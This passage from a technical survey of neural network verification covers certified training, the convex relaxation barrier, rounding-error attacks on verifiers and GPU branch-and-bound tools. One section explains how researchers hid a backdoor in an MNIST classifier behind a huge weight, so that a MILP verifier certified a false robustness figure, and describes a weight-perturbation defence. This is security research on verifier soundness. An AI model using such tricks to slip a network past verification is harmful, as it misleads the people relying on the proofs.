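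The exact solver lowered the provable error only slightly in two of the three settings. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, intervals alone gave a provable error of 8.21%, against 8.05% with the solver. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The difference was larger at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%. Interval bounds certify almost nothing on an ordinary network, but they were nearly exact on most of these networks. This contradicted the common view that better certified training needed tighter relaxations.

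Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its provable error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% error of random guessing among the 1,000 classes. But the network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Other ways to make networks verifiable

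CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic, then runs a single CROWN backward pass from the output to get a tighter bound. This avoids a backward pass for every hidden neuron. In the running example, it gives the same bound as CROWN, y ≥ −4.

In *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) report that CROWN-IBP improved on interval training's certified accuracy by up to 2.74% on MNIST and 9.16% on CIFAR, but took nine times as long to train, or about 27 times as long as ordinary training. Their own method, SingleProp, carries only half the width of each neuron's range through the network and assumes that the range is centred on the value for the unaltered input. This removes one of the two extra passes that interval training needs and makes training 1.5 to 2 times faster, but certified accuracy is slightly lower.

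Xiao and colleagues' ReLU stability training suits a different verifier, MIPVerify, because it penalizes unstable neurons and so leaves fewer case splits. Gowal and colleagues note that this method gives no useful measure of provable accuracy during training, so researchers can't tell how well it has worked until they run the solver. At ε = 0.3, attacks succeeded on 7.95% of images and the provable error was 19.32%, which left more than a tenth of the test images undecided.

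None of these methods certifies a network by training alone. Boopathy and colleagues point out that someone still has to run a verifier on each new input.

### Loose distances and missing counterexamples

On networks without such training, the bounds performed much worse. Even on small MNIST networks, the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance, and Tjeng and colleagues found that the gap grew with depth. In their example, a network robust to changes of 0.1 could be verified only up to 0.05.

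A failed bound also gives the user no counterexample to inspect or add to the training data. In the running example, interval arithmetic gives a bound of −8, but no input produces that value. The user cannot tell from such a bound whether the network has a fault or the verifier is too weak.

Researchers usually handled "unknown" answers by running an attack alongside the verifier. Attacks find many counterexamples, but not all. Gowal and colleagues show an "8" that survived an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts, although an exhaustive search found a change within ε = 0.1 that makes the network classify it as a "2". Tjeng and colleagues found that attacks were most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was just within ε. These borderline images are also the hardest to certify with a loose bound, so attacks and bounds tend to fail on the same inputs.

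### The convex relaxation barrier

To test whether better lines, better multipliers or a faster solver could close the gap, Salman and colleagues computed the best result that any such improvement could achieve.

Salman and colleagues considered every method that replaces each activation function, separately, with a convex region over its range of inputs. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle. This family includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual network. It also includes Dvijotham and colleagues' method, even though that method keeps the activation functions exact. Salman and colleagues prove that its best possible bound equals that of the tightest relaxation, for smooth activations as well as ReLUs. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

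To find where the barrier lies for a given image, the researchers solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, which gave the tightest pre-activation bounds possible with the triangles. They then solved one more linear program for each wrong label. Because the networks have thousands of neurons and the test set has 10,000 images, the researchers spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

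The table shows their bounds on the adversarial error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first two columns of results come from MIPVerify, with a limit of an hour per image.

| Training | ε | At least (MIPVerify) | At most (MIPVerify) | At most (best relaxation) | At most (Wong and Kolter's bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
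| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on attacks | 0.05 | 6.11% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| on attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the first four rows, the extra computation improved the fast bound by only 9 to 10 percentage points. On the network trained on attacks, at ε = 0.1, the best relaxation still failed to certify at least 27% of the test images, all of which MIPVerify had proved robust. No choice of slopes in CROWN or DeepPoly could have certified those images without splitting into cases.

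The looseness also distorts comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's bound certifies 29% of images on the network trained on attacks and 82% on the network trained with that bound. The gap is 53 points, but according to MIPVerify, the real difference in robustness is between 2 and 20 points.

Salman and colleagues also measured certified distances for ten images per network. On MNIST networks trained normally or on attacks, the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because the sample is small and part of each gap may be due to the attack missing closer adversarial examples.

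### Ways around the barrier

The barrier arises because each neuron is relaxed separately. Salman and colleagues list several ways to avoid it, including semidefinite relaxations, constraints that cover a ReLU together with its weighted sum, and case splits on unstable neurons. Joint relaxations such as k-ReLU also avoid it.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the limit while still relaxing each neuron separately. Like Anderson and colleagues' MILP constraints, its relaxation uses the range of each input to the neuron. On networks from ETH Zurich's collection, a fast propagation method based on this relaxation verified more cases than the best possible method subject to the barrier. So the barrier applies only to a particular family of relaxations, and other incomplete verifiers can do better.

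Salman and colleagues offer a second reply, that a loose bound may be good enough for training a network with a low provable error, as interval training had shown. The last two rows of their table support this, since the best relaxation came within 3 points of the exact error on the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. This answer works for people who control the training and can accept its effect on ordinary accuracy.

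### Certified and ordinary accuracy in 2026

Even training on attacks, which proves nothing about robustness, still makes networks less accurate. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ordinary one that gets 99.44% of unaltered images right. The robust ones get 82 to 94% of those images right, and 27 to 64% under a strong set of attacks at ε = 8/255. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images remains substantial when the robust and ordinary networks have the same architecture. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network got 49% of unaltered images right and had a certified accuracy of 32% at the same ε.

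Two papers from 2026 try to narrow this difference by distillation, using a network trained on attacks to teach one that a verifier can certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses seven-layer convolutional networks and, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same values of ε as the table of training results from 2018. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports gains in line with the best recent advances, but requires extra computation in training or verification. It leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because networks designed to limit how fast their output can change have clearly done better there than ReLU networks with certified training.

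Researchers also continue to train networks with bounds that are quick to compute and then verify the networks exactly, as Gowal and colleagues did. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) trains networks with interval bounds and then computes their certified accuracy with complete verification. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet experiments ran on a cluster with four H100 graphics processors per machine.

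## Did rounding errors undermine the proofs?

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but computers run both the verifier and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. In 2020 and 2021, two groups exploited this difference to make verifiers certify false properties. Their attacks relied on specially chosen images or networks built for the purpose, and rounding probably had very little effect on the published robustness figures. The earlier solvers based on logical case analysis offered no better protection, because Reluplex rounded its numbers too.

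### How rounding changes a sum

Double precision, the format most verifiers use, keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Computed from left to right, this expression gives 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 is rounded to 10²⁰, but reordering it as 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

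A verifier's own rounding can lead it to a false conclusion about the ideal network, meaning the network computed in exact arithmetic. Even a correct proof about the ideal network can fail for the network that actually runs, because that network rounds too. Its rounding errors depend on the order of its additions, which the weights do not specify and which depends on the software library and the chip.

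Rounding errors are not a concern in the running example, since they are around 10⁻¹⁵ and the property holds with a margin of 1. They matter when the margin is tiny or the intermediate numbers are huge.

### Reluplex gave up exact arithmetic first

Exact fractions, which general-purpose SMT solvers use, were too slow for Reluplex. A large network can require millions of pivots, and each one multiplies and divides fractions whose numerators and denominators may be very long. Katz and colleagues therefore used double precision and added a safeguard:

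1. After every 5,000 pivots, put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations and recompute the basic variables.
2. Add up the differences between these results and the program's current values.
3. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, rebuild the current equations from the original ones by a short series of pivots.

The rebuilt equations contain less error because rebuilding them directly takes far fewer pivots than the search did. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues state that the technique increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness".

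Reluplex's results are hardest to trust when it answers "no counterexample". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof depends on bounds that Reluplex derived from rounded equations, and the program kept no record that someone else could check. As future work, Katz and colleagues proposed repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic and producing proofs that a separate program can check.

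### Tolerances in MILP solvers

MILP solvers also use floating-point arithmetic, so they allow small violations of constraints, up to a limit called a tolerance. MIPVerify's encoding requires y ≤ u·z, where y is the neuron's output and z is 0 when the neuron is inactive. Suppose the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as zero. If u is 1, the "inactive" neuron can then output up to 0.00001, which is harmless, but if a carelessly chosen constant of 10,000 replaces u, it can output up to 0.1.

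This kind of error adds points that the network cannot produce, so it tends to create false counterexamples, which running the network exposes. The opposite error is worse because rounding makes a branch that contains a real counterexample look impossible, so the solver discards the branch and reports a proof.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) note that exact and conservative MILP solvers existed but were slow, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

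### Rounding outwards

DeepZ and DeepPoly handle rounding errors by always rounding in the safe direction. For example, a computer that keeps three decimal digits might have to bound a ReLU with pre-activation bounds −3 and 4. The upper side of the ReLU's triangle relaxation is y = (4/7)·x + 12/7, which equals 4 at x = 4.

| | Slope | Constant | Value at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4/7 | 12/7 | 4 |
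| Rounded to the nearest number | 0.571 | 1.71 | 3.99 |
| Rounded upwards | 0.572 | 1.72 | 4.01 |

With ordinary rounding, the computed upper bound is invalid because it lies below the ReLU's true output of 4. Rounding upwards makes the bound slightly loose but keeps it valid. DeepZ and DeepPoly store each coefficient as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. DeepZ also adds small error terms to allow for different orders of addition.

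Outward rounding loses some precision. During back-substitution, DeepPoly chooses a neuron's upper or lower formula by the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient's interval contains zero, the sign is unknown, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's numeric bounds instead. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can push a line across the curve it should bound, and DeepPoly then uses constant upper and lower bounds. Singh and colleagues say this happens often when the perturbation is small. Outward rounding also makes programming harder. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre and colleagues describe writing their own linear algebra functions for GPUPoly, the graphics-processor version of DeepPoly, partly to keep the rounding safe.

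The effect of outward rounding on speed is harder to judge. DeepZ was faster than Fast-Lin, which does not round outwards, but Singh and colleagues wrote the core of DeepZ in C, while Fast-Lin is in Python.

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues call Reluplex and Fast-Lin unsound for floating-point arithmetic and warn that both can miss violations. The criticism is correct, and Katz and colleagues had already conceded this for Reluplex. But DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of properties on the network used to compare them, so that comparison shows no sign that rounding errors inflated Fast-Lin's results.

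### Attacking proofs with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify without changing the network. They trained ordinary robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and then looked for images on which the proof would barely succeed:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust and darken it until the proof is about to fail. At that point, lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the image vulnerable.
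2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Alter the pixels of the resulting image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping each alteration that helps, until the running network misclassifies the image.

They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of convolution, 320 cases in all. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. In each case MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. The Winograd method, a fast way to compute convolutions that rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

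The starting images were artificial, since few photographs lie so close to the limit. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images, with adversarial examples that lie within the distance certified for the original image.

CROWN resisted Jia and Rinard's first attack because its bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify certified all of them. A loose bound stops certifying images well before the true margin reaches zero, and that gap can absorb rounding errors.

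Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to fool CROWN. Its early ReLUs are all always active, and in exact arithmetic the input to its last ReLU reaches zero but never exceeds it. A verifier typically merges always-active layers into one matrix, but the network computes them one at a time, so the two round differently. For all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found an input that activates the last ReLU and changes the classification.

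### Hiding a backdoor behind a huge weight

Zombori and colleagues used huge numbers instead of tiny margins. Their network has one input x between 0 and 1 and contains a neuron that computes

C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)

Here B equals 1 when x is at most 0.5 and is smaller otherwise. ω is a number such as 10¹⁷. For x ≤ 0.5 the true value of C is 1, and a network that adds the bias last computes it correctly. If a solver adds 1 to ω first, rounding removes the 1 and C becomes 0. The network then seems to give the same answer for every input, although its answer changes at x = 0.5.

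Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. MIPVerify missed the change every time. It still missed the change in nearly every case after they disguised ω as a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers.

They then built this switch into the MNIST network for which MIPVerify had reported an adversarial error of exactly 4.38%. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the altered network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the network behaves normally in tests. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can always trigger the switch. The true adversarial error is therefore 100%, although MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

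Zombori and colleagues also tried other verifiers, in tests they describe as preliminary.

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | not fooled | could not run |
| Neurify | fooled when the input region was large | wrongly "safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | fooled after a small change to the network | wrongly "safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for the rest |
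| RefinePoly | not tested | wrongly "safe" for 33 of 980 images, no answer for the rest |

Neurify's result may come from a programming fault, because some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with a MILP solver, and DeepPoly's outward rounding does not protect the solver's arithmetic. RefinePoly's 33 errors therefore don't show that DeepPoly alone can produce such errors.

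An ordinary attack would have exposed this backdoor, since projected gradient descent succeeded on more than 30% of the images. The attack did not expose a version triggered by a pattern of nine pixels.

The proposed defence randomly changes every weight by about one part in a billion before verification, which disrupts the cancellation of ω and −ω. In about half of cases the backdoor stops working, and in the rest it becomes detectable. In one test where it still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the images. The defence targets this particular trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

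### Was rigour lost?

In practice, verifiers lost little rigour by moving to bound propagation. Only the general-purpose SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, and they were too slow for these networks. Reluplex had already replaced exact fractions with rounded numbers, and Planet relied on GLPK, one of the solvers that Zombori and colleagues caused to return wrong results. Neither they nor Jia and Rinard attacked Reluplex itself, but Jia and Rinard cite reports that both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks.

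Bound propagation made it easier to protect proofs from rounding errors. It is a fixed series of additions and multiplications, and a program can round the result of each one outwards. The simplex search in Reluplex is harder to protect because rounded numbers also determine which step comes next. DeepZ and DeepPoly therefore gave a stronger guarantee against rounding errors than Reluplex, although Fast-Lin and CROWN did not.

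In the defence experiment, Zombori and colleagues changed the weights of the original MNIST network by up to one part in a million, and MIPVerify's verdict did not change on any test image. The published figure of 4.38% therefore did not depend on rounding error. This is only one network, but the result suggests that rounding matters much less when measuring the robustness of a network one has trained than when approving a network from someone who may want to cheat.

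### Soundness tests and checkable proofs

Ordinary programming errors can also make verifiers wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark of hidden counterexamples and exposed such bugs in leading verifiers. Every problem in the version used in the 2025 competition has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any claimed proof as a likely sign of a bug. A verifier that passes this test may still have errors.

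Checkable proofs offer more protection against rounding errors. In the running example, the triangles give a + b ≤ 4, while a counterexample needs a + b ≥ 5. The proof consists of the multipliers used to derive that bound: 1 for each triangle's upper limit and ½ for the equation a_in + b_in = 0. A small program can check them with exact fractions, so the proof can be valid even if the solver that found them made rounding errors. If the solver returned 0.4999 instead of ½, the checker could use the limits a_in ≤ 4 and b_in ≤ 4 to obtain a + b ≤ 4.0008, which still proves the property.

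Two papers from December 2025 develop this idea. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* sets out rules for combining such certificates across the steps of a proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* shows that the time needed to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

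Marabou produces proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Another group has since written a checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first such checker for neural network verification. Few other verifiers produce proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to make the proofs smaller so the method can handle larger problems.

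Proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible, but in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides up the input region always finishes and does its job correctly. The proof doesn't cover the interchangeable routines that examine each piece.

Even an exact proof describes an ideal network that computes without rounding. Murray (2026) writes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the vast majority of work on certification and verification has this limitation. Outward rounding does not automatically remove it. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³. In the order (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, every step is exact, so outward rounding gives the single value 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that starts with 2⁵³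 + 1 ends with 2⁵³, outside that bound. Continental has announced a verifier designed to cover different orders of addition.

Jia and Rinard suggested changing the network instead. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large enough, the computer can round away any error after each operation. The verifier and the running network then compute the same function.

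## What happened to exact verification once fast bounds existed?

Researchers built the fast bounds into exact verifiers, which need a bound for each case to determine whether to discard it or split it again. In 2017, most exact tools got these bounds from a linear programming solver. By the end of 2020, the fastest tools used bound propagation on a graphics processor and could check far more cases in the same time.

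### One search behind many tools

Reluplex and Planet came from SMT solving, and MIPVerify from mathematical optimization. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are also forms of branch and bound, the method MILP solvers already used. Here f stands for the quantity to be minimized, which is positive everywhere if the property holds (y + 5 in the running example). The search keeps a list of parts of the problem, which at first contains only the whole problem, and works as follows:

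1. Take a part from the list and split it into smaller parts.
2. Run the network on some input from each new part. If f is negative there, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Compute a lower bound on f for each new part. If the bound is positive, discard the part. Otherwise, add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, which proves the property.

A fuller version finds the exact minimum of f. It stores the smallest output found so far, discards every part whose lower bound is above that value, and stops when the smallest output and the lowest remaining bound are nearly equal. In the running example, the input (2, 2) gives f = 1 and the triangle relaxation gives f ≥ 1, so the two values are equal before any split.

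A verifier of this kind needs rules for what to split, how to compute the lower bound and which part to process next. The table lists these choices for the earlier tools and for BaBSB, which Bunel and colleagues designed. The entries for ReluVal and Neurify come from the longer version of Bunel and colleagues' study, published in 2020.

| Tool | What it splits | Lower bound | Next part |
|---|---|---|---|
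| Reluplex | a ReLU that repeated repairs have not fixed | simplex with loosely relaxed ReLUs | no priority |
| Planet | a ReLU, with no special rule for choosing it | linear program with triangles | no priority |
| MILP solver | a binary variable, which stands for one ReLU | linear program with fractional variables | the solver's own rules |
| ReluVal | the input range with the most influence | symbolic intervals | no priority |
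| Neurify | the ReLU with the highest gradient score | linear program | no priority |
| BaBSB | the input range whose halving most improves a fast bound | linear program with triangles, rebuilt for each part | lowest bound first |

Reluplex and Planet add the condition that f is at most zero and check whether the relaxed problem still has a solution, rather than computing the lower bound as a number. If there is no solution, the part contains no counterexample, just as if its lower bound were positive. Reluplex's repairs correspond to step 2, while Planet has no equivalent. Unlike the basic algorithm, both tools also learn from contradictions.

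### Choosing splits with a fast bound

Comparing the tools suggested two improvements. The first was to tighten the relaxation during the search. Planet builds one linear approximation of the network and reuses it, but a smaller part has tighter pre-activation bounds and therefore narrower triangles. In the running example, cutting the range of x1 from [−2, 2] to [0, 2] raises the lower bound on a_in from −4 to −2, which reduces the area of that neuron's triangle from 8 to 4. Bunel and colleagues recomputed all the bounds for every part and found that this helped most on deep networks.

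The second improvement was to choose splits more carefully. Their simplest method, BaB, halves the widest input range, even if the output hardly depends on that input. BaBSB instead tries halving each input range and computes Wong and Kolter's fast bound for both halves. It then chooses the split whose worse half has the best bound.

Suppose that in the running example x1 lies in [−1, 2] and x2 in [0, 1], and the task is to prove y < 0.3. The fast upper bound on y for the whole box is 0.5, which is too high to prove this.

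| Range to halve | Bound for the lower half | Bound for the upper half | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| x2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

BaBSB therefore halves the range of x1, and here the fast bounds already prove the property on both halves. In general they are too loose for that, so BaBSB uses them only to choose which range to halve. It then decides whether to discard each part using bounds from linear programs, so a poor fast bound can slow the search without making the answer wrong.

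### Better bounds against cheaper cases

Bunel and colleagues tested the tools on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and up to two hours per property. Reluplex solved 149 (79.26%), the most of any earlier tool. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) with a one-hour limit, and it reached Reluplex's 79% in about a hundredth of the time.

The new methods were slower on each part of the search. In the table, reluBaB is a version of BaB that splits ReLUs instead of inputs, and MIPplanet is Gurobi's MILP search with bounds from Planet's relaxation.

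| Method | Average time per part |
|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB spent six times as long on each part as Reluplex and about 1,200 times as long as Planet. It was still faster overall because it had to examine far fewer parts. Comparing pairs of methods shows where the savings came from:

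- BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose the input range to halve. On a sample of 20 properties, the better choice cut the number of parts about tenfold.
- BaB and reluBaB differ in whether they split inputs or ReLUs, which made little difference on these five-input networks.
- reluBaB and Planet both split ReLUs and use the same triangles, but reluBaB rebuilds them for every part. It solved many more properties.

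The last comparison is less controlled than the other two, because reluBaB uses the Gurobi solver and Planet uses the slower GLPK. But the faster solver cannot explain reluBaB's better result, since reluBaB took over 1,000 times as long per part as Planet. It must have done better because it needed fewer parts.

Bunel and colleagues also built artificial problems in which they could change one feature at a time, starting from a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. Every method slowed down when the network had more inputs or wider layers, or when the property held or failed by a smaller margin. Because the methods reacted similarly, they concluded that hard properties are hard in themselves and not just for a particular solver.

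### From five inputs to images

BaBSB was poorly suited to image classifiers, which have many inputs, because it has to try every input before each split. Two lines of work extended the combination of exact search and fast bounds to larger networks.

The ETH Zurich group presented RefineZono in 2019. It first analyses the network with DeepZ's zonotopes, then tightens the bounds of selected neurons with linear programs or small MILPs and feeds them back into the zonotope analysis. This can help in DeepPoly's two-output example, where c = ReLU(x1 + x2), d = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a later neuron receives c + d. DeepZ bounds this sum between −1 and 3, so the later neuron looks unstable. A MILP covering just these two ReLUs gives the exact range, 0 to 2. The neuron is therefore stable, and the zonotope analysis can handle it without adding error. RefineZono may still answer "unknown" when exact solving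 covers only part of the network.

In a 2020 study, the Oxford group kept the full search but changed what it splits. Their new method, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the lower bound, then splits the one with the highest estimate. It computes these estimates with the same kind of fast formula as BaBSB. In Wong and Kolter's bound, an unstable neuron can add a negative constant (−2 for each neuron in the running example), and splitting the neuron removes it. Bunel and colleagues report that this rule picked much better splits than Reluplex and Neurify did, and that it worked on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed. They also found that recomputing the bounds of only some layers was sometimes enough, which saves time on large networks.

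BaBSR still called a commercial solver to bound each new part. Linear programs take longer to solve as networks grow, and their solvers do not run well on graphics processors, so this step now limited the speed of the search.

### Replacing the linear program

In *Fast and Complete* (November 2020), Kaidi Xu and colleagues replaced the solver with CROWN. CROWN's original bounds were too loose for this, so the team first tightened them by optimizing the slopes.

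CROWN fixes each lower slope α by a rule, while the new method treats the slopes as adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 and follows the gradient of the final bound to improve it, much as training adjusts weights. In the running example with both inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, CROWN's slopes of 1 for a and 0 for b give y ≤ 1. As long as a's slope is at least as large as b's, the upper bound on y is a's slope minus b's, so following the gradient lowers a's slope and raises b's. Two steps of ¼ make both slopes ½ and the bound 0, which is exact.

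With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes can only match the linear program's bound. But in a deeper network, the slopes also determine the bounds of the hidden neurons. Optimizing all the slopes together tightens those bounds, which tightens the relaxation in later layers, so the final bound can be better than the linear program's. A linear programming solver can't optimize the pre-activation bounds this way, because the problem stops being linear once they become variables.

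The complete program works as follows:

1. Bound the whole problem with 100 steps of slope optimization.
2. Take up to 400 parts from the list (200 for the larger networks) and split one ReLU in each, using BaBSR's rule.
3. Bound all the new parts at once on the graphics processor, with ten optimization steps.
4. Discard the parts that these bounds prove and return the others to the list.
5. If the list reaches 12,000 parts, solve them with linear programs. Whenever one of these succeeds, try the larger part it came from, since a proof there removes all the smaller parts inside it.

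### Why the solver could not go entirely

Without step 5, the search would be incomplete. When CROWN splits a ReLU, it replaces the ReLU with a straight line but still considers every input in the original box, including those that do not fit the chosen case.

*Fast and Complete* shows that bound propagation can fail to prove a true property even after every ReLU is split. Its example is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, which is always zero, so f ≥ 0 holds. In one of the four cases after splitting, the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active. Only x = 0 fits this case, but CROWN minimizes f = 0 − x over the whole interval and gets −1, so the property remains unproved. A linear program includes the conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which rule out a negative f.

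The paper also states a theorem that the search is complete if linear programs detect every impossible case. The running example shows that this condition is too weak. On the original square, the case with a active and b inactive is possible, and there y = −(x1 + x2). This formula reaches 4 over the whole square, although y never exceeds 0 for inputs that fit the case. Because the case is possible, detecting impossible cases would not correct the bound. The implementation avoids the problem because its linear programs compute new bounds under the split conditions.

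### How much faster it was

Xu's team used a set of CIFAR-10 problems from earlier work, with three convolutional networks of 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. Each problem was to prove that no allowed change to an image could make the network give it one particular wrong label. The problems on the smallest network, Base, were grouped by how long BaBSR took, and "hard" ones took it more than 2,400 seconds. The table gives the average time and the share of problems unfinished after an hour.

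| Method | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 1,462 s, 17% | 2,172 s, 46% | 3,088 s, 79% | 2,843 s, 74% |
| BaBSR | 523 s, 0% | 2,875 s, 35% | 3,326 s, 50% | 2,855 s, 54% |
| BaB with learned splits | 207 s, 0% | 1,255 s, 16% | 1,642 s, 19% | 1,846 s, 18% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 16 s, 0% | 628 s, 13% | 511 s, 11% | 230 s, 4% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 12 s, 0% | 634 s, 13% | 375 s, 9% | 82 s, 2% |

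The new method was 44 times faster than BaBSR on the easy problems and 35 times faster on the Deep network. On the hard problems it was only 4.5 times faster, partly because the one-hour limit capped BaBSR's average time.

It won by examining more parts, whereas BaBSB had succeeded by examining fewer. On the hard problems it made about 97,000 splits on average, compared with 1,800 for BaBSR, but each split took around 0.007 seconds instead of 1.6.

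Fast bounds alone were not enough to speed up verification. When Xu's team kept the batches but switched off slope optimization, the easy problems took 587 seconds on average, slightly longer than with BaBSR. With optimized slopes but only one split at a time, they took 94 seconds, and with both batches and optimized slopes they took 12. The Oxford lesson that tight bounds are worth the extra computation therefore still held, but optimized slopes made those bounds much faster to compute.

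BaBSR could use only one processor core, while the new method also had a graphics processor. This explains only part of the speedup, since the new method was still much faster than BaBSR on a single core with no graphics processor. The Lagrangian decomposition in the table, developed at the same time by a team that included Bunel, also runs on graphics processors without a linear programming solver. It was about as fast as the new method on the Base network but almost three times slower on the Deep one. Most of the gain over BaBSR therefore seems to come from dropping the solver and using parallel hardware, and less from CROWN in particular.

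### Putting the splits into the bound

A few months later, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) removed the main reason for falling back on a solver. Its method adds each split condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β.

In the case above, where a is active and b is inactive, every input satisfies x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so adding β(x1 + x2) to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. The upper bound on y becomes (β − 1)(x1 + x2), and its largest value over the square falls from 4 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 1, which is exact. The program finds good values of β with the same gradient steps it uses for the slopes, and it can do this for many parts at once.

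Shiqi Wang and his co-authors report that branch and bound ran up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs. The method became part of α,β-CROWN (the α stands for the optimized slopes), which won the 2021 competition. The tool's creators came from both sides of the earlier divide. Wang had built ReluVal and Neurify, and Huan Zhang had built CROWN.

### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

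α,β-CROWN also won in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, and the 2026 results fit the same description.

| 2026 place | Tool | Score | Problems solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 |
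| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 |

According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines many of the methods from 2017 to 2020, including zonotopes, MILP solving and optimized slopes, with its own branch and bound. PyRAT is based on zonotopes and splits either inputs or ReLUs, depending on problem size. α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks, with its own bounds in the encoding.

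Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what the search adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimized slopes, and never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, as expected, since attacks find many of them without a search. SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The comparison is imperfect because α,β-CROWN has other refinements and ran on more of the benchmarks.

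### What became of Reluplex

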